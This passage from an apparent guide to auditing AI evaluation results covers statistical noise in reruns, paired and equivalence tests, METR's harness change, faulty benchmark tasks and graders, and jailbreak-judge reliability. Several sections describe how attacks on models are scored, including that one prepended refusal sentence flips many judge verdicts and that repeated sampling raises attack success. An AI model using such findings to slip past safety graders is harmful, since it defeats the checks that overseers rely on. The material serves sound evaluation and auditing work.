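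The same arithmetic shows how little a small test can detect. Suppose an auditor wants an 80% chance of noticing a true gap of 2 points, at the usual 5% significance level. Miller's formula for the number of questions in each run, without matching up the questions, becomes

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2p(1 − p)/0.02²

For p = 0.77 that is about 6,950 questions, or 35 times as many as GPQA Diamond has.

This calculation overstates the noise in a rerun because it treats each run as using a new random sample of questions. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) distinguishes noise due to the choice of questions from noise in the model's answers to a given question. An auditor who reruns the developer's 198 questions only has to account for the noise in the answers, because both runs use the same questions.

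Wang's analysis of many benchmarks suggests a rule of thumb that when two runs use the same questions, the standard error of their difference is about the same as that of a single score. Here that is 3.0 points instead of 4.2, so the gap between 74% and 80% is 2.0 standard errors, right at the conventional threshold for significance. Even that would be weak evidence of a real difference, because these scores were the lowest and highest from several settings, and the extremes of a group are always further apart than a typical pair.

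The rule also fits the agent data reasonably well. For an agent that solves 34.4% of 500 tasks, it implies a standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs, and Bjarnason and colleagues measured the same value for the agent with that score. But Wang's data come only from tests with right and wrong answers, so an auditor of a refusal test should measure the variation by running the test several times.

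More runs can make up for a shortage of questions. By the same rule, 18 runs by the developer and 18 by the auditor would be enough to detect a 2-point gap on these 198 questions. But if the developer ran the test only once, the auditor could not reliably detect a gap smaller than about 6 points, however many times the auditor repeated it, because the noise in the developer's single run stays in the comparison. So it is worth asking the developer for every final run, not just the one in the system card.

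Related questions reduce the effective size of a test. If the 100 refusal prompts were 20 requests in five wordings each, a model that refused one wording would probably refuse the others, and the test would provide much less information than 100 separate requests. Miller found that accounting for related questions roughly tripled the standard error on one reading-comprehension benchmark. Kaplan's safety tests use six paraphrases of each question, and he treats the question, not the paraphrase, as the unit in his statistics.

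### Comparing question by question

To compare two runs question by question, an auditor needs both runs' verdicts on each question, because the two percentages don't show which verdicts changed. The auditor can then count how many changed and in which direction. Suppose one run gets 146 of the 198 questions right (74%) and the other gets 158 (80%). Dividing the net change of 12 questions by the square root of the number of changed verdicts gives approximately how many standard errors the difference is from zero.

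| Verdicts that changed | From wrong to right | From right to wrong | Standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 41 | 29 | 1.4 |
| 36 | 24 | 12 | 2.0 |
| 16 | 14 | 2 | 3.0 |

Every row has the same two scores. With 70 changed verdicts, the runs agree no more than unrelated sets of answers would, and the gap between the scores could easily be chance. Wang's rule predicts about 35 changes between two runs of an unchanged model. If only 16 verdicts changed and 14 of them changed in the same direction, something other than chance probably improved the score.

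Comparing results item by item can also reveal a difference between runs with the same total. If both runs got 153 questions right but 70 verdicts changed, the auditor should suspect that the two setups differ. To learn how many verdicts change when the setup stays the same, the auditor can run their own setup twice. In one of Kaplan's tests, on 40 difficult mathematics and programming problems, an unmodified model got the same outcome twice on only 31.

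An average can also hide a change in one part of a safety test. Kaplan's first version covered seven kinds of behaviour. The overall score didn't change after harmful training, although self-interest and acceptance of human oversight clearly shifted. An auditor of a refusal test should therefore compare the results for each category, such as scams or weapons, as well as the overall score.

The paired comparison requires the developer to release the verdict on each item. The statistics are not difficult, and *evalci* (2026), a Python library, can run the comparison on files from two widely used harnesses.

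### When "no significant difference" isn't a match

Epoch AI compared developers' published GPQA Diamond scores with its own, using one model from each of eight developers. The gaps ranged from 0.2 to 2.8 points, and none was statistically significant. Epoch AI concludes that systematic overestimation is rare.

The data fit that conclusion, but they would also fit modest overstatement. Epoch AI's standard errors ranged from 2.0 to 3.2 points, so a developer could have overstated its score by 3 points without failing the test. Developers supplied the comparison scores for seven of the models. Six of those scores were higher than Epoch AI's, and the average difference across all seven was 1.1 points. If overstatement and understatement were equally likely, a split at least that uneven would still happen about one time in eight, so it isn't evidence of overstatement. But eight separate tests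 with such wide margins can't settle whether developers add a point or two.

A real fault can go unnoticed in the same way. Suppose a developer gets 153 of 198 questions right (77%), and the auditor's provider cuts off long replies, which turns eight correct answers into wrong ones. The auditor gets 73%. The gap is less than one standard error for independent runs, so a careless auditor would call the scores consistent. With ten runs on each side and a question-by-question comparison, the gap would be about four standard errors. Reading the replies to the questions whose results changed might reveal the fault even faster, since several would stop mid-sentence.

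Kaplan's September paper warns that "not significantly different" doesn't mean "equivalent", and it uses a method that medical researchers and others have long applied to this problem. The researcher decides in advance how large a difference can be in either direction before it matters, then calculates a 90% confidence interval for the difference between the two results. The results count as equivalent only if the whole interval lies within those limits, so a noisy experiment can't pass by default, because its interval will be too wide. This is the same as running two one-sided tests, one against each limit.

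Kaplan tested whether techniques that make a model cheaper to run also make its answers worse. A model judge rated each answer from 1 to 7, and he set the bound at 0.3 points before the main experiment. With 220 prompts, the intervals extended about 0.11 points on each side. The model passed the test with its numbers stored at 4-bit precision, but not at 3-bit.

He also checked the measuring procedure itself, and an auditor can copy two of those checks. First, he compared the unmodified model with itself, which should give a difference of zero, and got −0.05, with a 95% interval from −0.18 to 0.08. A related check used a faster way of running the model that in theory leaves the distribution of answers unchanged. It exposed two bugs in his code that would otherwise have looked like changes in quality. Second, he included modified models that he already knew were worse and confirmed that the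 procedure detected them.

For the refusal test, an auditor could run the harness twice with the same settings, then a third time after removing a refusal instruction from the system prompt. If the comparison can't detect that change, it probably can't detect an accidental change of similar size.

### METR's change of harness

METR faced most of these problems when it updated its time-horizon estimates to version 1.1. It moved from Vivaria, a harness it had built in 2023, to Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's harness. It also enlarged its task set from 170 to 228, removing 15 tasks, adding 73 and revising 53 of the others. A change in a model's estimate could therefore come from the harness, the tasks or chance.

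To isolate the effect of the harness, METR compared five models' results on the original tasks in both harnesses. It also compared the scores task by task, using a paired test for each model.

| Model | Time horizon in Vivaria | Time horizon in Inspect | Paired test of task scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 minutes | 6.0 minutes | Significantly higher in Vivaria |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 minutes | 59 minutes | No significant difference |
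| o3 | 94 minutes | 78 minutes | Significantly higher in Vivaria |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 122 minutes | 164 minutes | No significant difference |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 270 minutes | No significant difference |

All five horizons measured in Inspect fall inside the confidence intervals from Vivaria. For GPT-4o, the Vivaria interval runs from 4.2 to 18.1 minutes, so an auditor who looked only at the intervals would have accepted the Inspect result of 6.0 minutes as a match. But those intervals allow for a different choice of tasks, and METR used the same tasks both times, so, as METR says, they overstate the variation between runs. The paired test removes the variation between tasks, so it could detect the difference.

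Two significant results out of five are unlikely to be luck. If the harness had no effect and the tests were independent, two or more would be significant only about 2% of the time. METR thinks GPT-4o and o3 were somewhat sensitive to the scaffold, including the prompts, and that Vivaria's version suited them slightly better, though it doesn't know exactly why.

Claude Sonnet 4.5's estimated time horizon was 42 minutes longer in Inspect, although its task scores did not differ significantly. METR calculates the horizon by fitting a curve to the task results. At that length, the curve depends on a fairly small number of long tasks, so a few lucky runs can change the estimate substantially. An auditor who can choose should compare the task scores before the summary figure.

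METR also tested each task across the models and found a significant difference for only three tasks. With 170 tasks and a 5% threshold, chance could produce about eight, so those three are no reason to think that particular tasks broke when METR changed harnesses. On the enlarged set of tasks, three models got very similar horizons in both harnesses. For example, o3 got 116 minutes in Vivaria and 119 in Inspect. The harness therefore seems to have a small effect, which may depend on the tasks.

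METR re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models that had earlier estimates. Of the other 19, some were no longer publicly available, some would have needed major changes to the scaffold, and others were too far behind the best models of their time to affect the trend. For the oldest models, METR had to join old estimates to new ones. Nobody has checked the 19 remaining estimates in the new setup, and they aren't a random sample, so the agreement among the 14 may not hold for them.

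The larger changes came with the new tasks. GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%, from 138 to 214 minutes, which was still inside its old interval of 68 to 281. The horizon of an older version of GPT-4 fell by 57%. The estimated doubling time of the best models' horizons since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. Reporting only that the new estimates were generally within the old intervals would have hidden this faster trend, because changes that are each within the margin of error can together alter the trend. METR later corrected a separate mistake in its curve fitting, so its current figures differ.

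METR set a good example for auditors. It kept the tasks the same when it changed the harness, published the item-level data, and reported the two differences even though the headline estimates seemed to agree. But it did not state in advance how large a difference it would accept, so readers have to decide whether a drop from 9.2 to 6.0 minutes matters.

### A rule for auditors

The auditor should write down a tolerance before seeing the new score, and base it on how people use the published one. If a developer requires a 90% refusal rate for release and the published score is 94%, a 1-point difference changes little, but a 5-point difference could reverse the decision. If the test is noisy, the auditor should run it more times rather than widen the tolerance, because a wider tolerance would let a poor test pass more easily than a good one.

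For scores near 100%, it helps to compare failure rates. A fall from 94% to 91% means the model gave harmful help in nine of every 100 responses instead of six, an increase of half.

Suppose the auditor of the refusal test chooses a tolerance of 3 points, then runs the test several times, asks the developer for its repeated runs, and calculates a 90% interval for the difference. These invented results use Wang's rule for the noise.

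| Scores | 90% interval for the difference | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 94 and 91, one run each | −6.9 to +0.9 points | Inconclusive |
| 94.0 and 92.8, averages of six runs each | −2.8 to +0.4 points | Match |
| 94.0 and 88.0, averages of six runs each | −7.6 to −4.4 points | No match |

The possible verdicts must include "inconclusive", because many audits will reach it. The developer may have run the test only once, or the model may be too expensive to run six times. Auditors should then report the largest difference that the data can't rule out, here about 7 points, instead of reporting that the score reproduced.

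If the developer supplies a verdict for each item, the auditor should use these verdicts to calculate the interval, then read the replies to the items whose verdicts changed. An auditor who checks many scores should also expect some false alarms. If a system card has 40 correct scores, testing each one at the 5% level will still flag about two. Repeating the flagged tests with fresh runs will clear most of these.

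If a model judge did the grading, it adds some variation to the score. Kaplan had his judge rate a fifth of the answers twice. The two ratings matched 86% of the time and never differed by more than one point on the 7-point scale. An auditor can measure this variation by having the judge grade the saved replies twice, which costs much less than running the model again.

The report should give the configuration of both runs, as far as the auditor knows it. This includes the details listed in the International Network's guide, plus the interface, the dates, the reasoning setting, the number of failed or cut-off calls, and how the code scored those calls. For agents, the report should also give the scaffold, the time limit, the memory guaranteed to each task, and the memory use at which the system stops the task. It should give both memory values because Anthropic recommends setting them separately.

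The comparison should also account for the benchmark's version. Terminal-Bench now numbers its releases so that users can tell which old results remain comparable. If the first number changes, users must run the agents again; if the second changes, they need only regrade the saved outputs; and if the third changes, the old scores still apply. For version 4.0, the maintainers used Anthropic's method to choose memory and processing limits that don't affect the scores, and gave every task eight hours.

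When the scores don't match, the auditor should change one setting at a time, starting with the easiest to check. Comparing the exact text that each side sent to the model takes little effort and may reveal a missing system prompt. The auditor can then switch from another provider's interface to the developer's own, and after that try the developer's scaffold and memory limits. If the gap remains, the developer can run the auditor's copy of the code on its own machines. If the score returns to 94% there, the provider or the hardware probably caused the gap. If it stays at 88%, the cause is probably the code or a change in the model.

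## Checking the tasks and the graders

A rerun repeats any faults in the tasks and the grader, as the false refusal on prompt 37 showed. To catch them, an auditor has to compare what each task requires, what the grader accepts and what the model wrote.

### Six kinds of fault

Some tests are too strict. *SciCode-Verified* (Hu, Deng and colleagues, 2026) audited SciCode, a benchmark of research-level scientific programming problems. One SciCode test compared numbers so closely that ordinary rounding made every correct program fail.

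Other tests are too weak. A different SciCode test asked for six steps of a matrix calculation, but its symmetrical starting values made the calculation break down before the sixth, so a flawed program could pass.

Instructions can leave out something the grader requires. One SciCode problem has two valid answers that differ only in some signs. The prompt didn't specify which to give, and the grader accepted only one.

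The reference answer can be wrong. A formula used for another SciCode answer had −2 where it should have had +2, so programs with the right formula failed.

Grading code can misread an answer. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a task that asks for a list of drugs in SMILES, a notation that writes a molecule as a string of characters. The grading script searched the list for drug names such as "Foscarnet", so it couldn't recognise a correct answer. Code that reads a model judge's verdict can fail in a similar way. If the judge writes "not a refusal" and the code searches for "refusal", it records a refusal.

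A model judge can also grade a response incorrectly. *Findings from a pilot Anthropic–OpenAI alignment evaluation exercise* (OpenAI, 2025) reports OpenAI's half of a 2025 exercise in which the two companies ran their internal safety tests on each other's models. In one prompt, a landlord wanted to keep out babies, old people and disabled people without admitting it. The grader passed Claude Sonnet 4, which declined to advise on discrimination, but failed Claude Opus 4, which explained how to screen tenants by lawful criteria that apply equally to everyone. OpenAI considers the failing grade a mistake. Someone could argue that lawful criteria also make good pretexts for discrimination, so the auditor needs the written definition of harmful help to decide whether the response should have failed.

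Most of these faults lower a model's score on a test of ability. If the test measures whether a model could help build a weapon, a lower score makes the model look safer, so rejecting correct answers matters as much as accepting wrong ones.

### OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro

SWE-Bench Pro takes its programming tasks from the history of real software projects. The model reads a description of a change and writes the code, and hidden tests check the result. OpenAI had found serious faults in SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* retracts that recommendation and estimates that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks are broken.

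An automated filter read the instructions, the tests and models' attempts for all 731 public tasks and flagged 286. OpenAI then reviewed the flagged tasks in two ways. In the first, AI agents with access to each task's code investigated it several times, and a researcher made the final judgement. This review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Separately, five experienced software engineers examined each flagged task and found 249 broken, or 34.1%.

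The reviewers looked for overly strict tests, prompts that omit requirements, misleading prompts, and tests that check too little of the requested change. They disagreed most about tests that check too little, which the engineers chose as the most common issue for 9.4% of the benchmark, compared with 4.1% in the agent-assisted review. OpenAI explains that the original developers often wrote tests for one particular change, so the tests can reject a different solution that works equally well.

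The other 445 tasks got no such review. If a tenth of them are broken, the true share of broken tasks is between 33% and 40%, depending on which review one starts from. The reviewers may also have called some sound tasks broken, because they saw only tasks that the filter had already marked as suspicious. An auditor can test for both errors by mixing randomly chosen unflagged tasks with the flagged ones, without telling the reviewers which are which. If 60 such unflagged tasks all proved sound, the auditor could be fairly confident that no more than about 5% of the unflagged tasks are broken.

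"Broken" also can't mean "impossible to pass". OpenAI reports that the best models' pass rate rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and 80.3% is about 587 tasks. If 200 tasks are broken, only 531 are sound, so the top model must have passed at least 56 broken ones. By the engineers' count of broken tasks, it passed at least 105.

Tests that check too little and so accept incomplete work can explain some of these passes. But in the two reviews, this was the main fault in only about 30 and 69 tasks, so the model must also have passed some tasks with other faults. It may have worked out a missing requirement from the surrounding code, made the expected choice by luck, or seen the project's real solution during training.

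The audit therefore shows that many verdicts are unreliable, but not how inaccurate the top score is. The model could have solved anywhere from about 70% to 100% of the sound tasks. To narrow that range, an auditor needs task-by-task results, with separate pass rates for sound and broken tasks.

### Repairing SciCode and grading again

Hu and colleagues repaired their benchmark and measured how much the repairs changed the scores. One expert audited each of SciCode's 65 test problems, starting by running the reference solution against the problem's tests. A second expert then tried to refute every fix. The team dropped one problem because its specification did not determine a unique answer, and corrected 262 faults in the others.

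Of those faults, 192 made the grader reject correct solutions, 8 made a test too weak, and 62 did neither. Proofreading would have missed most of the 192, because 150 of them take specialist knowledge of physics or mathematics to notice. The scoring rule made the damage worse, because a model gets credit for a problem only if it passes all of its several subproblems. Faults that reject correct solutions affected 54% of the subproblems but 91% of the problems.

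Twelve models scored between 45% and 60% on the original subproblems and between 84% and 98% on the corrected ones. On whole problems, their scores rose from 9–27% to 69–92%.

These gains combine the effects of corrected prompts and corrected grading, because the team fixed both before running the models again. To separate the two effects, Hu and colleagues also applied the corrected grading to the models' original outputs. The table shows the share of 287 subproblems that each model passed, for the four models with all three results.

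| Model | Original | Same outputs, corrected grading | New outputs, corrected prompts and grading |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 55.7% | 69.7% | 95.1% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 57.5% | 68.3% | 97.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 53.0% | 61.0% | 92.3% |
| GLM-5.2 | 50.2% | 58.5% | 84.3% |

Regrading produced only 20% to 35% of each model's gain. That share slightly understates the effect of regrading, because the team had changed the required form of 16 functions, which alone could make old code fail. The rest of the gain came with the corrected prompts and new answers. Chance variation in the new answers could explain a few points, but hardly the 25 or more that each model gained at this step.

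The corrected prompts contain more information, so they might have made the problems easier. Hu and colleagues answer that they added only what a well-posed problem needs. Their answer is convincing for a sign convention that no solver could have guessed. Other additions require more judgement, and the same team wrote them, approved them and reported the results, with no outside validation.

An auditor who has only the saved outputs can correct the grading but not the prompts. If a prompt left out a requirement, the saved answers can't show what the model would have done with full instructions. The auditor should then report the regraded score and list the items with faulty prompts separately, rather than count them as the model's failures.

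Faults can also change a ranking. Seed 2.1 Pro came first on the original whole problems and sixth on the corrected ones. But it had led by only one problem out of 64, and most models ran once, so chance could explain some of the change.

Old software caused some of the errors. For five groups of reference answers, the same reference code gives different values with newer libraries. The team also graded every solution in two software environments, one from 2024 and one current, and accepted a pass in either. This added seven to nine passing subproblems for each of the four models it examined, mostly because the older environment lacked a plotting library that one problem loads.

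### How graders judge refusals and attacks

Safety tests are harder to grade than programming tests because a program can't check the answer by running it. A jailbreak test usually reports the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests for which an attack got the model to comply. The grader, which researchers often call the judge, may also be a classifier trained for the job.

Errors by model judges can affect the alignment results in system cards. Anthropic has used its open-source tool Petri in the alignment assessment of every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. In Petri, one model simulates the scenarios and another scores the transcripts for misaligned behaviour.

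The joint exercise in 2025 showed how grading errors can distort a comparison. OpenAI tested both companies' models on a version of StrongREJECT, a jailbreak benchmark, with 60 forbidden questions in about 20 variations each. Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 scored slightly below OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini. After reading a large selection of the errors, OpenAI concluded that grading mistakes explained most of this gap. The grader had trouble with replies that redirected a request instead of bluntly refusing it, and the Claude models redirected more often.

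OpenAI's finding favoured a competitor, which makes it more credible. OpenAI also didn't blame the grader for every poor result. It says its older models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, really did perform much worse. But reading only the recorded failures can't reveal harmful replies that the grader passed, so a full check also needs a sample of the successes.

The choice of metric probably magnified the effect of these mistakes on the score. OpenAI reported the average score on the most harmful 10% of attempts, about 120 of 1,200. If the grader wrongly gave the worst possible mark to 5% of a perfectly safe model's replies, those 60 mistakes would fill half of the worst 120 attempts, and the model would score 0.5 instead of 1.

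Two judges can also disagree about the same replies. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) used both GPT-4o and Claude Haiku 4.5 to grade about 3,150 replies in ten languages. Claude Haiku 4.5 marked 478 replies as unsafe, 15% more than the 417 GPT-4o marked. In Korean it marked 44% more (49 against 34). The paper calls the differences minor, and the gap between the two totals is about 2% of all the replies. On a separate set of 300 replies, human graders marked 136 as unsafe and GPT-4o marked 150. As with two runs of a test, similar totals can hide many opposite verdicts, so an auditor should compare the graders reply by reply.

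An opening apology can fool both text matches and model judges. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) tested judges on harmful replies from a set of 596 human-labelled replies. Adding one refusal sentence to the start, without changing the harmful text, reversed between 39% and 88% of the model judges' verdicts. Replacing the refusal test's text match with a model judge might therefore not fix prompt 37.

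### How false alarms distort a low failure rate

Even a fairly accurate judge can give a very misleading result when harmful replies are rare. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, give the formula. If α is the true rate of harmful replies, the judge will on average report

TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of harmful replies that the judge marks as harmful, and the false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of safe replies that it marks as harmful.

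Suppose a judge catches 90% of harmful replies and wrongly flags 5% of safe ones.

| True rate of harmful replies | Rate the judge reports | Share of flagged replies that are really harmful |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 47.5% | 95% |
| 10% | 13.5% | 67% |
| 2% | 6.7% | 27% |
| 1% | 5.9% | 15% |
| 0% | 5.0% | 0% |

If a grader wrongly marks one in twenty harmless responses as harmful, a harmless model appears to fail 5% of the time. For a model that gives harmful help 1% of the time, the reported rate is almost six times the true rate. If a developer halves the true rate from 2% to 1%, the reported rate falls by only about an eighth.

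The auditor can rearrange the formula to estimate the true rate: subtract the FPR from the reported rate, then divide by TPR − FPR. A reported 6% then becomes 1.2%. But if the judge's FPR is really 3%, the estimate is 3.4%. To measure an FPR near 5% to within one percentage point, people would have to label about 1,800 safe replies.

*How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* recommends measuring a judge's precision on replies that people have labelled, and using it to correct the attack success rate. Precision, shown in the last column of the table, depends heavily on how common harmful replies are. An auditor who measured it on a set where half the replies were harmful would get 95%, and would then barely correct the score from a test where precision was actually 15%. The labelled replies should therefore come from the test under audit.

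When failures are rare, it is usually easier for a person to read every reply the judge flagged. In a test with 1,000 replies and a true rate of 1%, that means reading about 59 replies to find nine harmful ones. The judge missed one more harmful reply among the other 941, so the auditor should also read a random sample of those. The refusal test has only 100 replies, so a person could read them all in an afternoon.

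### When attack success rates can be compared

Readers often compare attack success rates across papers, or across models in one paper, to decide which model is safer or which attack is stronger. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that many of these comparisons are invalid because the rates measure different things or measure them badly.

One common difference is the number of attempts. Huang and colleagues reported an 89% success rate for their attack on a Llama 2 model and 31% for a rival method. Their attack sampled 392 replies to each request, under 49 settings, and used a scoring model to pick the one most likely to count as a success, while the rival method got one reply per request. A request with a 1% chance of working on each attempt has a 98% chance (1 − 0.99³⁹²) of working at least once in 392 attempts.

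Chouldechova and colleagues then tested how often repetition succeeds without an attack. They sent each of 160 plain requests to a small Llama 2 model 50 times at a high temperature, and 83% of the requests got at least one reply that counted as a success. The best of 17 jailbreak methods in an earlier study had reached 88% on the same model, though with a different judge. A new attack that gets many attempts should therefore have to beat plain repetition with the same number of attempts.

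Repeating a request also gives the judge more chances to make a mistake, as *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) notes. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of safe replies and its errors are independent, a model that never gives harmful help would appear to fail on 98% of requests after 392 attempts at each. Real errors are probably related, which would lower the figure, but an auditor should check the flagged replies behind any rate that counts a request as failed if even one of many attempts is flagged.

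Some of the requests may not be harmful. The earlier study's prompts included a request for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed its ten prompts about political activities and judged that complying would clearly break OpenAI's policy for one, be borderline for seven, and be clearly allowed for two. A model that answers the allowed ones gets a worse safety score for doing what its developer intended.

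Using the same judge for both models doesn't guarantee a fair comparison either. In one of the paper's examples, two models each give harmful replies half the time, and the judge classifies about 80% of each model's replies correctly. Yet it labels 46% of the first model's replies harmful and 60% of the second's. This happens if it catches 76% of the first model's harmful replies and flags 16% of its safe ones, but catches 90% and flags 30% for the second. In practice, Andriushchenko and colleagues found that their judges often mistook a particular safe behaviour of Claude 2.1 for a harmful one, but rarely made that mistake with other models.

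Before comparing two success rates, an auditor should check that both tests used the same requests, number of attempts, rule for combining attempts, and definition of success. The auditor should also measure the judge's errors separately for each model and each attack. If the papers don't report these details and the individual replies are no longer available, the auditor can't correct the comparison.

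A valid comparison may still be a poor measure of harm. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 79% rely mainly or entirely on the share of replies that pass or fail. Only 36 distinguish levels of severity, and only 14 of those give a principled reason for them. The review also found that 81% test only known types of risk with predefined triggers. The benchmarks typically report a single figure with no confidence interval.

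Yu and colleagues suggest multiplying the share of harmful requests that a model doesn't refuse by how often people make such requests. Claude 3 Haiku refused 97.8% of self-harm prompts and 84.8% of prompts for sexual content. After weighting by real chat data, sexual content accounts for about 800 times as many unrefused requests as self-harm. That ratio comes from multiplying their inputs, because two of the four products in their table are wrong. The weighting measures how often users might encounter a failure but not how bad it would be, so a rare category can still matter most.

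### AI agents that look for faulty tasks

Experts are expensive, and a benchmark can contain thousands of tasks, so several teams have used AI models to look for faults. Tu and colleagues built BenchGuard, which gives a model a task's instructions, reference solution, grading script and software environment, and asks it to look for contradictions among them. Auditing 50 complex biology tasks with five models cost less than $15.

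BenchGuard found 12 faults in ScienceAgentBench, a set of 102 scientific data-analysis tasks that experts had already reviewed several times. The benchmark's creators confirmed all 12. One fault was that the instructions named one data file but the reference solution used another. These results are good evidence that the tool finds real faults that people missed, but they can't show how many faults it overlooked, because they include only the ones it found.

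BIXBench, a biology benchmark, is a fairer test because experts had independently revised some of its tasks. Tu and colleagues split those revisions into 24 faults. The five models together exactly identified 20 of them, and Claude Opus 4.6 alone identified 13. Using several models finds more faults but also produces more false alarms for people to check.

*Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, May 2026) applied a similar method to 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. Its tool, Auto Benchmark Audit, reported major faults in 25.7% of the tasks. The rate was 42.2% for safety and alignment benchmarks, the highest of the nine fields. About half of the faults in that field were grading faults, such as unreliable model judges.

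The team checked 56 of the reported major faults by hand. It confirmed 73% fully and 91% at least partly. Because the sample is small, the true rate of full confirmation could plausibly be from about 61% to 85%. The sample came from 12 benchmarks that developers use to demonstrate their latest models, so the rate may not hold for safety benchmarks.

The safety figure also depends on what the team counted as a safety benchmark. The tool reported major faults in 7% of the tasks in OS-Harm, which tests agents that operate a computer, but in 98.5% of the entries in BenchmarkCards, a collection of documentation about benchmarks. The second result probably reflects the use of the tool on unsuitable material more than the quality of safety tests.

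The tool also missed some faults. The maintainers of Terminal-Bench 2 had independently fixed 21 faults, and the tool fully identified 14 of them. On SWE-Bench Pro, it marked 85 tasks as having major faults and another 142 as having minor ones, while OpenAI's reviews found 200 and 249 broken tasks. Some of that difference comes from definitions. The tool classifies a gap as minor if a competent developer could bridge it with some effort, and OpenAI's reviewers may have counted some of those tasks as broken.

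Wang, Bianchi and colleagues found that removing the flagged tasks raised average scores by 9.9% on SWE-bench Verified and 9.6% on Terminal-Bench 2, and changed some rankings. A higher score doesn't by itself show that the removed tasks were faulty. If a model solves 70 of 100 tasks and someone removes ten that it failed, its score rises to 78%, even if all ten were fair. The risk of removing fair tasks that models failed is greater when the auditing model can see which attempts failed, as it could in one version of the tool. The team tested whether failed attempts caused that version's extra findings and concluded that they did not. Repairing the tasks and rerunning the models, as Hu and colleagues did, gives stronger evidence than removing the tasks.

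Dong (2026), in *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, measured false alarms when a model checks programs instead of benchmark tasks. The model read each SciCode program eight times. Of the programs that had passed their tests, it flagged 68.7% at least once. Many of the complaints were that a program for one step didn't solve the whole problem. After Dong reworded the request to make clear that each program only had to solve one step, the false alarm rate fell to 36.0%, but the share of defective programs the model caught also fell, from 87.7% to 72.8%.

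Even after the rewording, a single reading flagged 61.7% of defective programs and 19.8% of correct ones. If a model had the same rates when checking 1,000 benchmark tasks, 100 of them faulty, it would flag about 240 tasks, and only about one in four of those flags would be correct. The true false-alarm rate may be lower, because Dong took SciCode's verdicts as ground truth, and some of them may be wrong. In two of Dong's other studies, some flags on supposedly clean items pointed to real mistakes Dong had made in building those items.

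People therefore have to confirm the models' findings, which costs far more than running the models. OpenAI's engineers alone made 1,430 separate assessments, five for each of the 286 flagged tasks. For a specialist benchmark such as SciCode, the reviewers also need to know the science.

An auditor with a limited budget can begin with checks that need no judgement. Each task's reference solution should pass the task's tests, and an empty or deliberately wrong answer should fail them. An AI agent can then read every task, and experts can review the ones it flags and a random sample of the rest. The experts should also read some of the model's answers that the grader passed and some that it failed, before they see its verdicts.

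## Checking the analysis behind the headline number

Even when the tasks are sound and the grader is accurate, a script has to turn the verdicts into the published figure. For the refusal test, that takes a few lines of code. Other evaluations fit a statistical model to thousands of results, and a mistake in that step usually produces a plausible number rather than an error message.

### A sign error in structural biology

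In the early 2000s, Geoffrey Chang's research group published the structures of two proteins that carry substances across cell membranes. The group worked them out by firing X-rays at protein crystals, a method that relies partly on small differences between paired measurements. An in-house program swapped the two measurements in each pair, which reversed the sign of every difference, so the group fitted its protein models to a mirror image of the correct map. *Retraction* (Chang, Roth and colleagues, 2006) began the withdrawals, which eventually covered five papers.

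*Analysis of errors in the structure determination of MsbA* (Jeffrey, 2009) investigated why nobody had noticed. Jeffrey took X-ray data from two other proteins, reversed the sign on purpose and ran the standard software. The usual quality statistics hardly changed. For the higher-resolution dataset, one of the most useful was 73.5% for one version and 73.6% for the other. A scientist with data at that resolution would still have caught the error, because the map would fit only mirror-image amino acids. But Chang's first structure had a much lower resolution, at which it is very hard to see which way a protein's helices twist.

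The one warning sign was a high mismatch, 45%, between the first model and measurements held back from the fitting. The group blamed disorder in the crystal and fitted 16 copies of the model at once. The extra flexibility lowered the mismatch to 38%, even though the structure was wrong.

The Scientist quotes a researcher named Higgins, who recalled knowing that the structure was wrong but being unable to prove why. The proof came from a new experiment. In September 2006, five years after the first paper, Roger Dawson and Kasper Locher published a sharper structure of a related protein, which conflicted with Chang's. Outsiders could not look for the error in the program's source code because it was unavailable. Testing the program on sharp data from a protein with a known structure would probably have revealed the fault.

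An evaluation script can contain the same kind of error. Suppose a script compares the refusal test's model with its predecessor but subtracts the scores in the wrong order. A fall of three points then appears as a gain of three, and either result would look plausible. An auditor can catch this by giving the script made-up verdicts in which the new model refuses nothing.

### How METR calculates a time horizon

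METR's time horizon has a more complicated analysis, and METR publishes both the code and the data. An agent typically attempts each of 228 tasks eight times. METR then models the agent's chance of success, p, on a task that takes a person time t as

p = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β)

The chance of success is one half when t equals h, so h is the 50% horizon. The slope β determines how quickly that chance falls as tasks get longer. The software fits h and β for each agent by maximum likelihood, choosing the values that make the observed passes and failures most probable. Tasks from a large family of similar tasks get less weight, so 16 related tasks count as much as four unrelated ones.

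Rearranging the formula gives the task length at which the agent succeeds with any chosen probability p:

horizon at p = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

The 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β), where h is the 50% horizon and β is the slope, so it depends heavily on the slope. An agent with a 50% horizon of 12 hours has an 80% horizon of 71 minutes if its slope is 0.6, but only 45 minutes if its slope is 0.5. These slopes are invented, but 0.6 is close to what METR's estimates imply for Claude Opus 4.6.

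The curve has only two parameters, so it can't fit easy and hard tasks separately. One of the original paper's main authors explains in a note for METR that an agent can therefore get better at hard tasks and end up with a lower 80% horizon.

### The penalty on the slope

Until 3 March 2026, METR's code did not maximise the likelihood alone. For each agent, it in effect maximised

10 × (log-likelihood) − β²

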